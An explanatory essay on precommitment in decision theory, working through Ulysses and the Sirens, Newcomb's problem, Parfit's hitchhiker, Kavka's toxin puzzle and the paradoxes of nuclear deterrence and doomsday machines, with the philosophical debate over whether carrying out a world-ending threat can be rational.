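# Binding oneself to a policy that may later seem mistaken, and the case where the policy ends the world

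## What does it mean to bind oneself to a policy?

To bind oneself, or to precommit, is to fix a future act now so that one's later judgement cannot change it. Precommitment is a topic in decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose given what it wants and believes. Binding is useful because other people, and one's own later self, respond to what one is going to do. It is puzzling because an agent can have good reason to promise an act but no reason to perform it when the time comes.

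The standard example comes from Book 12 of Homer's *Odyssey*. Ulysses has to sail past the Sirens, whose song draws sailors to their deaths, and he wants to hear it and live. In the English text at the Perseus Digital Library, he orders his men to tie him upright to the mast, and to tie him more tightly if he begs them to let him go. According to the Dickinson College Commentaries, the crew tighten the ropes until the ship is out of range of the song. Ulysses knew he would want to be freed, so he arranged beforehand for his crew to refuse.

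### Acts and policies on a small decision tree

Decision theorists compare options by their expected utility. An outcome's utility is a number that measures how much the agent values it, and an option's expected utility is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. In symbols, EU(a) = Σ P(o if a) × U(o), where a is the option and o runs over the outcomes. In an example from *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (Topper, 2020), a bet with a half chance of 100 units of utility and a half chance of nothing has an expected utility of 50.

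Now suppose a skipper may make a crossing tomorrow. There is a storm on 20 mornings in 100. A crossing in calm weather is worth 10 to her, a crossing in a storm is worth -50, and staying in port is worth 0. Before she chooses, she will read the barometer, which falls on 16 of the 20 stormy mornings and on 8 of the 80 calm ones. Her decision tree therefore starts with the barometer falling or holding steady, which she does not control, and on each branch she then chooses to sail or stay.

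Sailing is an act. A policy is a complete rule that says what she does in each situation she may meet, so here it has to cover both readings. She has four to pick from:

| Policy | Expected utility per morning |
|---|---|
| Sail if steady, stay if falling | 5.2 |
| Stay whatever the reading | 0 |
| Sail whatever the reading | −2 |
| Sail if falling, stay if steady | −7.2 |

The 20% chance of a storm is her prior, the probability she holds before she sees the evidence. She updates it when she reads the barometer. The barometer falls on 24 mornings, and 16 of those bring a storm, so a fall raises her probability to two thirds. On the other 76 mornings it holds steady, and only 4 of those bring a storm, so a steady reading lowers her probability to about 5%. The table ranks the policies ex ante, before she knows the reading. A ranking she makes after seeing the barometer is ex post with respect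 to the reading, but still ex ante with respect to the storm.

In this tree the two rankings always agree. Sailing has an expected utility of about 6.8 on a steady morning and −30 on a falling one, so at each point she prefers the act that her best policy prescribed. A decision rule is dynamically consistent if its later choices match the plan it selected earlier. *Implementing Resolute Choice Under Uncertainty* (Jaffray, 2013) explains in general why people who maximise expected utility and update by Bayes' rule (the ordinary rule for revising a probability on evidence) are dynamically consistent. The value of a whole plan is a sum of parts, one for each thing the agent might learn, and each part is the probability of learning it times the expected utility of what the agent then does. The agent can therefore maximise any one part without reducing the others.

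That argument assumes that the probability of each branch stays the same whatever the agent plans to do there. This is true for the skipper, because planning to sail if the barometer falls does not make it more likely to fall. Where the assumption fails, a maximiser can approve a plan in the morning and reject it in the afternoon without making any error in reasoning.

### Causal and evidential decision theory

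The formula for expected utility doesn't specify what "the probability of this outcome if I do that" means. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* distinguishes evidence from causation using the example of a coin of unknown bias that is tossed and lands heads. The result is evidence that the next toss will also land heads, but it doesn't cause it to.

Under evidential decision theory, an agent judges an act by what it is evidence for. The agent supposes that it has performed the act, revises all its beliefs accordingly, and considers how good it then expects the world to be. Under causal decision theory, the agent judges an act only by what it would cause, and holds fixed whatever the act cannot influence, including the past.

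Newcomb's problem is the usual test. It involves a predictor (often called Omega), an imagined being that reliably forecasts the agent's choices and acts on the forecast. The predictor has set out two boxes. One visibly holds $1,000. The other holds $1,000,000 if the predictor forecast that the agent would take only that box, and nothing otherwise. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) discusses a version in which the predictor is right 99% of the time. An evidential theorist takes only the second box, because doing so has an expected value of $990,000, against $11,000 for taking both. A causal theorist takes both, because the money is already there or not, and taking both gains $1,000 in either case.

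### Parfit's hitchhiker

The two theories agree about the next case, from the philosopher Derek Parfit, and both seem to get it wrong. An agent is dying in the desert without cash. A driver offers a lift to town in return for payment there, but she will have no way to make the agent pay once they arrive. But she is very good at telling whether a promise is sincere, and she will not carry someone who is going to cheat her.

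Yudkowsky and Soares value the rescue at $1,000,000 and let the driver be right 99% of the time; the payment in their version is $1,000. The wiki entry *Parfit’s Hitchhiker* sets it at $100, which makes the refusal look pettier. With the smaller sum, and a driver who errs equally often about honest and dishonest passengers, the two policies come out as follows:

- Pay on arrival: 0.99 × ($1,000,000 − $100) = $989,901.
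- Refuse on arrival: 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,000.

The policy of paying is worth almost a hundred times as much as the policy of not paying. At these stakes, paying is the better policy if the driver is right more than about 50.0025% of the time. Arbital's *Parfit's Hitchhiker* likewise remarks that a driver who is merely fairly good at reading faces would be enough to make the problem matter.

Once the agent reaches town, it knows that it got the lift, whether through luck or honesty, and has only to choose whether to pay the $100. The causal theorist reasons that nothing done at the cash machine can put anyone back in the desert. The evidential theorist already knows they have arrived, so paying would be evidence only of losing $100. Both keep the money. Since both can foresee this while they are still in the desert, neither can sincerely promise to pay, and the driver leaves them there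 99 times in 100.

The condition in Jaffray's argument separates this agent from the skipper. How likely the hitchhiker is to arrive in town depends on what it would do there. Refusing to pay leaves the agent $100 better off if it arrives but cuts its chance of arriving from 99% to 1%, and someone already at the cash machine sees only the $100.

An agent that foresees it will refuse to follow through can respond in two ways. In Jaffray's account, the *sophisticated* chooser predicts what it will later want, rules out every plan it would abandon, and picks the best of those left. For the hitchhiker, that means giving up on the lift. The *resolute* chooser, an idea Jaffray takes from the philosopher Edward McClennen, treats its earlier and later selves as partners and sticks to the plan that serves them jointly. Jaffray acknowledges that it is not clear why the later self should cooperate.

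### Three ways to bind oneself

One way to bind oneself is to leave the later self no choice. Ulysses used an *outside device*, the ropes and a crew under orders. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) distinguishes such force from a milder arrangement that only changes the price of backing out, such as a pension scheme that deducts part of each salary, charges a heavy penalty for withdrawals and requires a month's notice before leaving. A hitchhiker could do the same by signing a contract in the desert to forfeit $500 if the $100 goes unpaid. Once in town, paying would be cheaper than defaulting, so causal and evidential theorists alike would pay. Devices like this raise no deep question about rationality, because when the moment comes the agent either has no choice or has an ordinary reason to comply. But they require money and forethought, and one may not be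 available in the desert.

An agent can also bind itself from within, by *changing its disposition*. In an example Parfit draws from the strategist Thomas Schelling, a robber threatens to shoot a man's children unless the man opens his safe. The police are fifteen minutes away, and the father thinks the robber will probably kill the whole family even if he obeys, to leave no witnesses. He takes a drug that makes him briefly irrational, and he invites the robber to go ahead and shoot. Threats no longer work on him, so the robber's best option is to leave before the police arrive. Taking the drug was sensible, even though the plan depends on the father acting irrationally afterward. Causal decision theorists can describe Newcomb's problem in the same way. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on causal decision theory explains, they may grant that it is rational to cultivate a disposition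 to take one box and still hold that taking one box is irrational.

In the most disputed form of binding, the agent decides as though it had committed itself, without ropes or drugs to hold it to the policy. It pays in town because paying is part of the policy it would have chosen in the desert. The philosopher Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle isolates this form by ruling out other means of commitment, such as side bets and hypnosis. A billionaire offers a million dollars to anyone who, at midnight, intends to drink a toxin the following afternoon. The toxin causes a day of painful illness but no lasting harm, and the money arrives in the morning, before the time for drinking. Almost anyone would accept a day's illness for a million dollars, but by the afternoon drinking gains nothing, and a person who sees that will find it hard to form the intention at all.

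McClennen and David Gauthier hold that a rational person who did well to adopt the plan will drink. They think being rational means deliberating in the way that best serves one's concerns, and acting on the result even when that act, taken alone, does not serve them best. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on dynamic choice reports no general agreement on this, and some philosophers think the advice to drink counts against the theory that gives it.

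Yudkowsky and Soares take a similar position on the hitchhiker. Under their functional decision theory, an agent treats its decision as the output of a fixed procedure and asks which output would lead to the best result, given that an accurate predictor's forecast depends on the same procedure. They argue that if it is rational to precommit to something, it is also rational to act predictably as though one had, so the agent doesn't need to arrange a commitment device for every occasion. Updateless choice is a related approach, in which an agent chooses the policy that is best according to its prior beliefs and follows it regardless of what it has since observed. Academic philosophers have not generally accepted the argument. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz published his journal referee report on Yudkowsky and Soares's paper to explain why it has struggled to gain acceptance in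 his field and why he thinks the account is wrong.

Only a device that works by force guarantees follow-through, meaning that the person carries out the committed act once its condition is met. A person who relies on character or resolve can still reconsider at the cash machine.

### Why a policy may later seem mistaken

People think again for different reasons, and the reasons do not have equal force.

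*An unlikely bad branch came up.* The skipper sails when the barometer is steady, but a storm comes anyway on about one such morning in nineteen. When it does, she will wish she had stayed in port, but the storm gives her no reason to think her policy was wrong, because its value of 5.2 already accounts for those mornings. The hitchhiker's plan likewise accounted for the $100 from the start, although having to pay it was never unlikely.

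*The beliefs behind the policy were false or incomplete.* Suppose the barometer has been broken all along and its readings are unrelated to the weather. Sailing on the 76 steady mornings in 100 then has an expected utility of −1.52 per morning, and the skipper would have done better always to stay in port. Or suppose the driver works for a rescue service and picks up everyone she finds. The policy of paying would then have brought no benefit, even when judged from the desert. In these cases the agent objects to the plan itself, which it would not have made had it known the truth.

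*The later judgement is in error.* The Sirens' song makes Ulysses ask for release from the mast, though he is no better informed about them than he was the day before. Something milder happens to people who mean to save for retirement but prefer to spend the money each time they have it. Experiments on how people and animals discount future rewards suggest that someone who prefers the larger of two rewards when both are far off can come to prefer the smaller one when it is close. Pelc (2026), in *Ulysses Unbound*, puts the difficulty as a question for his graduate students: how do the shipmates know which Ulysses to trust? The question is harder than the poem makes it look, because if the song changes what Ulysses wants but leaves his reasoning intact, then by the ordinary standard of expected utility he makes no mistake when he asks for release.

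Whether an agent should carry out the policy may depend on the case. An agent whose later judgement is disturbed has good reason to keep to what it decided with a clear head, and one that has found its barometer broken has equally good reason to drop the plan. The bad branch is harder, because there the earlier and later judgements can both be correct. The agent also cannot always tell which case it is in, since a man under the spell of a song may be quite sure that he has discovered an error in his earlier beliefs.

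The stakes are highest in cases like the most extreme form of nuclear deterrence. An agent commits itself to destroying the world if an enemy attacks, because an enemy who believes the threat will almost certainly not attack. If the enemy attacks anyway, the agent must decide whether to carry out a policy that can no longer prevent the attack and will kill everyone.

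## Can it be rational to commit to an act that would end the world?

Committing to an act that would end the world can have a higher expected value than not committing, even though carrying it out would be the worst thing the agent could do. In *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence*, Kavka (1978) worked out when this happens, using a hypothetical superpower he calls N. Its leaders see the threat of nuclear retaliation as their only reliable protection against a rival. They are confident the threat will work if they mean it, and they fear that leaks or spies would expose a bluff. They also know that retaliating after a surprise attack would kill many millions of innocent people and might put enough fallout into the atmosphere to destroy the human race.

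An agent is in what Kavka calls a *special deterrent situation* when it reasonably and correctly believes four things:

1. To prevent an extremely harmful and unjust offence, it probably has to intend to inflict a harmful sanction on innocent people if the offence occurs.
2. Having that intention would very likely deter the offence.
3. The offence and the sanction would both do very great harm, in roughly similar amounts, or the sanction would do less.
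4. If the offence occurred anyway, the agent would have conclusive moral reasons not to apply the sanction.

The need for a real intention is the most restrictive of these conditions. An enemy responds to what it believes, so a convincing bluff would work just as well, and Kavka therefore expected few actual cases in which a real intention is needed. But a bluff is unlikely to work if the defender is a poor liar, is a group that must decide collectively, or faces a shrewd enemy who knows it well.

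The requirement of similar harms seems to exclude anyone who would answer an attack on one country by destroying every country. Nine years later, Kavka's *Moral Paradoxes of Nuclear Deterrence* replaced this requirement with a test of expected value. The probabilities and harms, taken together, must substantially favour having the intention, which they can do even when the threat is to end the world.

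### What the commitment is worth

Let peace be worth 0, an unanswered attack −100 and the end of the world −1000. Suppose the enemy has a 20% chance of attacking if the defender has made no commitment, and a 1% chance if the defender is committed to a retaliation that kills everyone. These numbers are only illustrative.

| Policy | Chance of attack | Value if attacked | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
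| No commitment | 20% | −100 | −20 |
| Commitment to retaliate | 1% | −1000 | −10 |

Before any attack, committing to retaliate is twice as good as not committing. But once an attack has come, retaliating is worth −1000 and holding back is worth −100, so a defender who retaliates makes the outcome ten times worse by its own standards.

Kavka points out that retaliation could be rational, though immoral, for a defender that has lost its own country, wants revenge and is indifferent to foreigners. But here the end of the world is bad by the defender's own values, so retaliating would be both irrational and immoral.

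Committing is better than staying open to attack only if the end of the world is less bad than −2000. The commitment has an expected value of 1% of the value given to the world's end, while staying open to attack has an expected value of −20. More generally, committing is better only if the ratio between the two harms is smaller than the ratio between the two chances of attack, which here is 20 to 1. The result also depends on the committed defender's chance of being attacked. If the world's end is valued at −1000, the advantage of committing disappears when that chance is 2% instead of 1%.

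Many people would put extinction far below −2000 on this scale, particularly if they count the loss of all future generations. If extinction is set at −1,000,000, the commitment scores −10,000, and it would be worth making only if it reduced the chance of attack to less than 1 in 50,000. Someone who thinks no lesser loss can compare with extinction should look only at how likely extinction is under each policy. That rules out the commitment in this example, since it carries a 1% chance of ending the world and the alternative carries none.

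But an unanswered attack might also end the world, through its effects on the climate or a wider war. If more than 5% of such attacks did so, then having no commitment would carry an extinction risk of over 1% (20% × 5%), and the threat to destroy everyone would be the safer policy for humanity. So even if we assign extinction a very low value, we can't tell whether the commitment is rational without some estimate of what happens when nobody retaliates.

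### Intending what it would be wrong to do

When the calculation favours committing, it favours forming an intention that it would be wrong to act on. Kavka's first paradox is that an agent can be right to form the intention to perform an act in some situation, even while knowing that the act would be wrong there. This conflicts with what he calls the Wrongful Intentions Principle, that it is wrong to intend what one knows to be wrong. Philosophers rarely argue for the principle, but he finds it at least implicit in Aquinas, Kant, Bentham and Sidgwick, among others.

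Ordinary cases support the view that intending a wrongful act is itself wrong. A man who fails to carry out a planned murder only because his victim dies of a heart attack seems as bad as a murderer. Making the intention conditional doesn't seem to excuse it either. Someone who resolves to kill his neighbour at the next insult gets no credit if the neighbour stays polite.

Kavka answers that people judge an intention by the act it leads to because an intention usually has no other important effect. But a deterrent intention also changes what the enemy does, and if it succeeds, the agent never has occasion to act. An agent can want to have the intention for that effect without any desire to carry it out.

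The argument also needs a moral premise. Kavka assumes that one should do whatever has the best expected consequences when enormous harm is at stake and people will probably suffer serious injustice otherwise. This holds only if doing so carries at most a small risk of doing something inherently evil, such as deliberately killing the innocent. Someone who forbids even the small risk can reject the premise and avoid the paradox, but Kavka thinks such a view pays too little attention to what happens to people.

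One critic, the philosopher James Sterba, offered the counterexample of a gunman who sincerely threatens to shoot you unless you hand over your money. The gunman expects not to have to shoot, but his intention is still plainly wrong. Kavka replies that this gunman isn't preventing an injustice. If you had stolen the money from him, and he needed it back for an emergency operation to save his child's life, it would be much less clear that he was doing wrong.

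Another critic, Douglas Lackey, argued that the graver the retaliation, the surer one must be that deterrence will work, and that nuclear weapons require near certainty. Kavka answered that the gravity of the offence also counts, so less than near certainty may be enough. The break-even calculation includes both considerations, but for a threat to end the world it mostly supports Lackey's view, because the worse extinction is relative to the attack, the closer to certainty the defender has to be.

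### Can a rational agent form the intention?

Kavka's second paradox is that a rational and good agent cannot form the intention to retaliate, even where forming it would be right. Such an agent knows that after an attack the reasons against retaliating would be conclusive. She isn't good if she doesn't accept them as conclusive for her, and she isn't rational if she accepts them but is still disposed to retaliate. She can pledge to retaliate, but that is only trying to form the intention. A vengeful person can form it, because he wants to punish the offender at any cost to others. In his later book, Kavka states a version about rationality alone, in which it would be rational to form the intention but a fully rational agent cannot do it.

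The toxin puzzle tests this claim in a case without moral stakes. A billionaire offers to pay someone for intending to drink a toxin, whether or not she drinks it. Kavka (1983), in *The Toxin Puzzle*, supposes that a brain scanner can reliably detect the intention. She first considers intending to drink and then changing her mind after midnight, but with that plan she doesn't intend to drink; at most she intends to intend it. The contract forbids outside devices. As a last hope, she looks for evidence that only people who drank have won the money, which would make her case resemble Newcomb's problem, but a private investigator reports that nobody has had the offer before.

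Kavka concludes that intentions are like beliefs. Nobody can come to believe something just because there is a prize for believing it, since a prize isn't evidence. Likewise, a prize for intending to drink the toxin isn't a reason to drink it. *So why can't you intend to drink the toxin?* describes a popular way of putting this, which is that the million dollars is the wrong kind of reason, because only a reason to perform an act can be a reason to intend it.

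If Gauthier is right that drinking the toxin is rational, a clear-headed person can intend to drink it. Levy rejects this solution in *On the Rationalist Solution to Gregory Kavka's Toxin Puzzle*. Gauthier once defended the equivalent claim about deterrence, which depends on whether carrying out the threat can be rational.

The toxin puzzle is an imperfect analogy for deterrence. The person who receives the billionaire's offer knows that in the afternoon she will have to choose whether to drink the toxin, and that she will have no reason to drink it, whereas a defender who intends to retaliate if attacked expects never to face the choice of whether to do so.

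In *Deterrence and the Fragility of Rationality*, Kroon (1996) argues against Kavka using the fact that the intention to retaliate is conditional. He thinks the best argument for Kavka's side is roughly that, to intend to retaliate if attacked, an agent has to imagine the attack and decide what to do based on commitments she really has. On this argument, a rational agent's commitments count against retaliating, so she will decide against it.

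Kroon thinks this leaves out emotion. When the agent imagines her country destroyed, after everything she has done to show how much she cares about preventing it, she finds that she wants revenge more than the best outcome. In that imagined scene she can decide to retaliate without acquiring someone else's values, because her anger comes from attachments she already has. She therefore keeps the weapons ready, and enemies who know what anger is like have good reason to fear her.

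Kroon argues that a rational person may be able to overcome her anger but has no reason to, since it protects her. If the enemy attacks anyway and she retaliates, she acts irrationally, and Kroon accepts that she then turns out to be less than fully rational. He calls this bad luck, because another agent with the same state of mind, whose enemy held back, would still count as fully rational.

The account is more persuasive about revenge than about ending the world. Anger at an attacker is a motive for hurting the attacker, and Kroon grants that people feel it less dependably on behalf of an ally. It is harder to see why it would lead someone to also kill people in neutral countries and the survivors of her own. Kroon also may not have described an intention, since the agent's settled preference is still not to retaliate, and the enemy fears that she will lose control. He can reply that even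 if her state of mind isn't a rational intention, it may still be a serious threat, planned in advance, which is enough for deterrence.

### Becoming someone who would retaliate

If Kroon is wrong, a good agent who needs the intention must first become a worse person. This is Kavka's third paradox, that it can be morally right for a rational and good agent to try to corrupt herself. The father who took a drug to defeat the robber gave up his reason for only a few minutes, but Kavka's agent has to change her values, perhaps through re-education that leaves her caring more about retribution than about innocent lives. By the same argument, a leader who is already vengeful enough to deter the enemy would do wrong to reform.

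Bluffing looks more practical than remaking one's character. Kavka points out that the agent can bluff while she tries to change herself, and that if the offence is terrible enough, even a small chance of success makes the attempt worthwhile. He also considers an objection from Thomas Nagel, who thought the idea of justifiably sacrificing one's moral integrity was incoherent, because if the sacrifice is justified, one's integrity is intact. Kavka replies that starting the process may be justified even if it leaves the person less virtuous than before.

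Pruss (2025), in *Nuclear deterrence, part I*, asks whether a leader may acquire a disposition to all-out retaliation if it is morally certain that having the disposition will prevent the attack. He takes such retaliation to be wrong, and he used to think that acquiring the disposition was wrong too. He changed his mind because of a case in which you are trapped in a maze full of lethal dangers, with headphones connecting you to an expert who you are morally certain is benevolent. You will survive only if you obey instantly, so you train yourself to follow the expert's instructions blindly. This disposes you to shoot an innocent person if the expert tells you to, but the training still seems right because you are sure that the expert never will.

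One might object that obeying the expert is normally harmless, whereas all-out retaliation is always wrong. Pruss replies that retaliation isn't always wrong, for example when the enemy has already destroyed 99.9% of the leader's arsenal and the rest is aimed only at military targets. But another difference is that the leader's willingness to do the wrong thing is exactly what deters the enemy, whereas the willingness to shoot innocent people is an unwanted side effect of obeying quickly and doesn't help you get out of the maze.

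The argument also depends heavily on certainty. Pruss says he isn't sure what to think if there is a 10% chance that the expert is not so benevolent. The committed defender in the calculation above faces only a 1% risk, but it is a risk of everyone's death, so it would be a stretch to say his argument permits her commitment.

### Bluffs and doomsday machines

A leader who cannot form the intention to retaliate, or doesn't want to, may still threaten it. In a second post, Pruss considers a leader who makes this threat while planning not to carry it out. Promising retaliation would be wrong, because the promise would be false, but he argues that threatening isn't promising. Suppose a thief in a bathing suit, clearly unarmed, has grabbed your phone. You point a realistic fake pistol at him and shout at him to drop the phone. This is deception, but Pruss doesn't think it is a lie. You are trying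 to frighten the thief, which takes much less than making him believe you will shoot, and if he runs off unharmed he can hardly complain that you betrayed him. Pruss worries that the bluffer deliberately acquires a reputation for wickedness, but he suggests that a moderate suspicion is enough to produce the fear.

A bluff never ends the world, because an attack would go unanswered. On the figures above, a bluff that convinced the enemy as well as the real commitment does would leave a 1% chance of attack and score −1, against the real commitment's −10. A less convincing bluff would still score better than the real commitment if it kept the chance of attack below 10%.

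Kavka discusses a similar idea called existential deterrence, which holds that simply having nuclear weapons is enough to deter an attack, since no plausible political gain is worth even a modest risk of nuclear retaliation. He accepts that this describes cautious governments fairly well. But he wants a policy that would also work against a reckless leader and would never fail even once, so he thinks it reasonable to prefer the greater credibility of a real intention to retaliate. That preference is harder to defend when the retaliation would kill everyone. Greater credibility makes an attack less likely but its result much worse, and which effect is larger depends on the same ratios as before.

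The remaining possibility is to arrange things so that nobody has to decide. Schelling observed that an extra option can harm a clear-headed person when someone else is predicting what she will do, although in a private choice she could just ignore it. Kavka lists among the known paradoxes of deterrence that someone may deter better with fewer options. A defender who is free to choose after an attack will compare −100 with −1000 and hold back, so an enemy who can work this out has little to fear. If the defender can no longer hold back, the enemy must expect to be destroyed. The defender has lost an option it would want in 1% of cases, but the chance of attack has fallen from 20% to 1%.

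The doomsday machine, an idea associated with the strategist Herman Kahn, is the extreme form of binding oneself to a policy. It would automatically destroy all human life if an enemy attacked. Like the ropes that held Ulysses, it leaves its owner no choice later. It can deter an attack only if the enemy knows about it and its owner cannot switch it off. An owner who could switch it off after an attack would have every reason to, so the enemy would expect restraint.

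The owner of such a machine doesn't need to intend the retaliation or become vengeful. Kavka notes that an automatic retaliator has no intentions, and that the person who sets it up intends to prevent an attack and, at most, to risk starting a process that ends in disaster. The philosopher Gerald Dworkin thought this was no moral improvement. He compared two imaginary defences, each able to deflect half of the incoming missiles. One can only send them back to where they were launched, while the other sends them to enemy cities to deter an attack. He thought only the first was permissible, even if the same number of civilians would die, because the second uses the danger to civilians as its means of deterrence.

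Kavka replies that people may sometimes shift a danger onto others. Someone in a room with dynamite that is about to explode may throw it out of the window, although it could injure passers-by. Whether the machine is justified then depends mainly on whether its benefits outweigh the risk. It has no advantage in this respect over a leader who is sure to retaliate, since each ends the world in 1% of cases. But using a machine that nobody can switch off removes the chance that a real leader would relent after an attack or recognise a false alarm in time.

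## If the commitment was rational, is it rational to carry it out?

Suppose the defender has committed herself to destroying the world if attacked, and the enemy attacks anyway. On the illustrative figures used above, retaliating is now worth −1000 and holding back is worth −100. Retaliation cannot undo the attack, and there will be no later enemy to deter. The philosophers who argued about this case in the 1980s and 1990s mostly agreed that the commitment could have been worth making, and they agreed on how bad each choice would now be. They disagreed about whether the reasons for making the commitment are also reasons for carrying it out.

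### Gauthier's argument for retaliating

In *Deterrence, Maximization, and Rationality* (1984), David Gauthier argued that they are. MacIntosh (1991), in *Retaliation Rationalized*, reconstructs his reasoning, which has four main steps:

1. It is rational to do whatever has the highest expected utility, and forming an intention is one of the things an agent can do.
2. Forming a sincere intention to retaliate has the highest expected utility, because it makes an attack much less likely. So it is rational to form it.
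3. An intention is rational only if the intended act is rational too.
4. So it is rational to retaliate after an attack, provided that nothing has changed except what the agent had already allowed for, the failure of her threat.

The proviso lets the agent drop an intention if she finds that her circumstances are quite different from those she expected, or that she never had a good reason to form it. An attack meets neither condition, because she took the chance of an attack into account when she committed herself.

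Kavka also accepts the third step, but he reasons in the opposite direction and concludes that a rational agent cannot form the intention. The step therefore doesn't favour either of them, and Gauthier needs a reason to start from the intention.

His reason is that an agent who judges every act by its own consequences does worse by her own standards. MacIntosh calls her a straightforward maximiser and contrasts her with a disposition maximiser, who first adopts whichever disposition it is best to have and then acts on it. On the figures above, the straightforward maximiser cannot make a credible threat and expects −20, while the disposition maximiser expects −10. Gauthier concludes that an act can be rational because it expresses a disposition that was best to adopt, even if the act does only harm.

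MacIntosh worries that this is wishful thinking. It would help the defender if retaliating were rational, but that doesn't make it rational. Gauthier could answer that rationality, unlike truth, is a matter of what serves an agent's aims, so usefulness is relevant. MacIntosh objects that even though the intention has to be capable of causing retaliation to deter anyone, forming it could be rational and the retaliation it causes irrational.

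### Making oneself act irrationally

David Lewis rejected the third step in *Devil's Bargains and the Real World* (1984). He treats forming the intention to retaliate and later retaliating as two acts, and judges each on its own merits. Gauthier had argued that anyone who accepts a deterrent policy cannot consistently reject the acts it requires. Lewis sees no inconsistency, because his two verdicts are about different acts. In his view, the defender should form the intention but should not retaliate, though unfortunately the first act may cause the second.

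Parfit took the same view of rationality in the case of the father who takes a drug to defeat the robber. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), he also describes two people on a desert island who can each see how the other is disposed to act. One of them, say a woman, has a bomb that could destroy the island. She makes herself into someone who always carries out her threats, even at her own expense, and forces the other, a man, to work for her by threatening to set off the bomb. He frees himself by becoming someone who always ignores threats. One day she forgets that he has changed and threatens to set off the bomb unless he gives her a coconut he has just picked. He refuses, and she blows them both up.

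Each of them had good reason to acquire their disposition. If an act is rational whenever it comes from a disposition that was rational to acquire, then it was rational for him to die for a coconut and for her to kill them both over one. Parfit thinks it was rational for the man to become someone who ignores threats but irrational for him to ignore this one. A defender of Gauthier's argument can say that the islanders were unlucky, since her lapse of memory was improbable and his policy had served him well until then. But the man knew when he refused that it would kill him, and the woman had nothing left to gain by setting off the bomb.

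In *Assure and Threaten* (1994), Gauthier replies to an objector who holds this sort of view and who, he says, might be Parfit. He grants that the view is consistent but objects that it requires a person who reasons perfectly to outwit her own rationality to get what she wants. He thinks people accept this because they compare acts with beliefs. A belief can be useful but false, since truth is a standard independent of usefulness, so it seems that a disposition to act could be useful even if the act is irrational. Gauthier denies that acts have a standard independent of usefulness. He judges ways of deliberating by how well a person's life goes when she uses them, counting the acts they make possible as well as those they recommend. On his view, an act is rational if the best way of deliberating would select it.

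Gauthier illustrates this with the toxin puzzle. Suppose the donor would also pay someone who spent the night strapped to a couch, with a tube in her mouth and a timer set to release the toxin in the morning. A miserable night and a day's illness would be worth enduring for a million dollars. Making up her mind to drink would earn the same money without the miserable night, so Gauthier thinks this must be rational too, and that a person who sees why will go on to drink. The objector agrees that it would be rational to make up her mind, if she can, and denies only that it is rational to drink in the morning. The woman on the couch doesn't face that question, because by then she has no choice.

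### Does the case ever arise?

Lewis's position also raises the question of how to judge the character of a missile officer who forms the intention to retaliate. The officer may be doing the best thing anyone could do for his country, but he is now ready to massacre people for no purpose. Lewis thinks the officer does right in forming the intention and would do wrong in carrying it out. Lewis declines to combine these into a single verdict, which he thinks only a Last Judge would need to do.

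Lewis compares the puzzle to a bargain in which the Devil takes your soul and saves seven others. A Christian should say that the Devil has no power to make such an offer, and Lewis thinks paradoxical nuclear deterrence is equally unreal. After a large attack, a commander would not know how much of his country was left, what the enemy had still to fire, or whether a counterattack might stop the war. Retaliation might be useless, but he could never know that. His intention could therefore be to retaliate only if that seemed right at the time, and Lewis thinks this would be frightening enough to deter any enemy.

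A defender who threatens to end the world can't use this way out. However little she knew after an attack, she would know that killing everyone couldn't save anyone. Lewis would have to rely on his claim that deterrence doesn't need such a threat. If he is right about what deters enemies, the commitment was a mistake from the start, because a limited threat would have deterred them just as well at less risk.

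### Justifying the threat and its use together

In *Nuclear Intentions*, Dworkin (1985) agrees with Lewis about rationality. He says that a person who carries out a threat it was rational to make may not be irrational herself, but her act is irrational because she has reasons against it and no independent reason for it. He takes a different view of morality, arguing that someone entitled to make a threat needs no separate moral justification for carrying it out.

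One of his examples is a fund for the victims of road accidents. The state announces that drunk drivers will have to pay into it, whether or not they have hit anyone. The state would have no right to take their money without the announcement. Once it is made, the drivers have no complaint, because they knew about the fine, could have avoided it, and had no right to drive drunk. The reasons that justify announcing the policy also justify collecting the fines.

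Dworkin argues that bombing civilians in nuclear retaliation is wrong because threatening them is wrong. The connection between threat and act might seem to imply instead that a justified threat to end the world would make it permissible to end the world. But most of the people whom retaliation would kill are civilians, who have attacked nobody, and he holds that it is wrong to threaten them. A threat against all of humanity is worse in this respect, since it includes people in countries with no part in the quarrel.

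Dworkin doubts, on both factual and moral grounds, that one could justify the threat to such people by telling them that they stand to gain from it. The argument would be most plausible in the case described earlier, where an unanswered attack is itself quite likely to end the world, because a bystander might then be safer if the defender commits herself. But that is a reason to accept the threat before an attack, not a reason for a bystander who is still alive afterward to accept being killed.

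### Which moment counts?

Gauthier's 1984 argument faces another difficulty even if one accepts its third step. MacIntosh reports that Vorobej, in *Gauthier on Deterrence* (1986), grants that an act is rational if it expresses the best disposition, but points out that the best disposition changes. It is best to be disposed to retaliate before an attack but not after one. So by Gauthier's own standard, retaliating after an attack is irrational. And if it is rational to intend only rational acts, intending to retaliate was irrational too.

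Gauthier can reply that this counts the same harm twice, since the defender already weighed the possible failure of her threat when she adopted the disposition. Dworkin supports him. A person may decide that she should never have made the commitment, or her values may change, but Dworkin thinks the failure of a threat alone does not justify recalculating, because failure was always possible.

Dworkin is right that a failed threat doesn't prove that the commitment was a mistake. Vorobej can accept this, because he needs to claim only that the agent should have whichever disposition is best in her current situation. MacIntosh adds that her situation has changed, because when she first chose, deterrence was still possible and the harm of retaliation was only a risk.

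A second reply is that it is best to be the kind of person who stands by old dispositions. MacIntosh answers that the same problem applies to what kind of person to be, since being someone who stands by them is best before an attack, but being someone who reconsiders them is best afterwards.

He also considers whether a disposition might be irrevocable, like a doomsday machine inside the head that would set off the retaliation whatever its owner then wanted. This avoids Vorobej's objection, but only because the owner no longer has a choice. MacIntosh compares this to a murderer who puts slow poison in someone's soup and repents once the victim has eaten it, when there is no antidote. He killed the victim freely, but he made that choice before the soup was eaten. Similarly, a defender with a machine in her head isn't deciding anything after an attack, so we can ask whether it was rational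 to install the machine, but not whether she is rational to retaliate.

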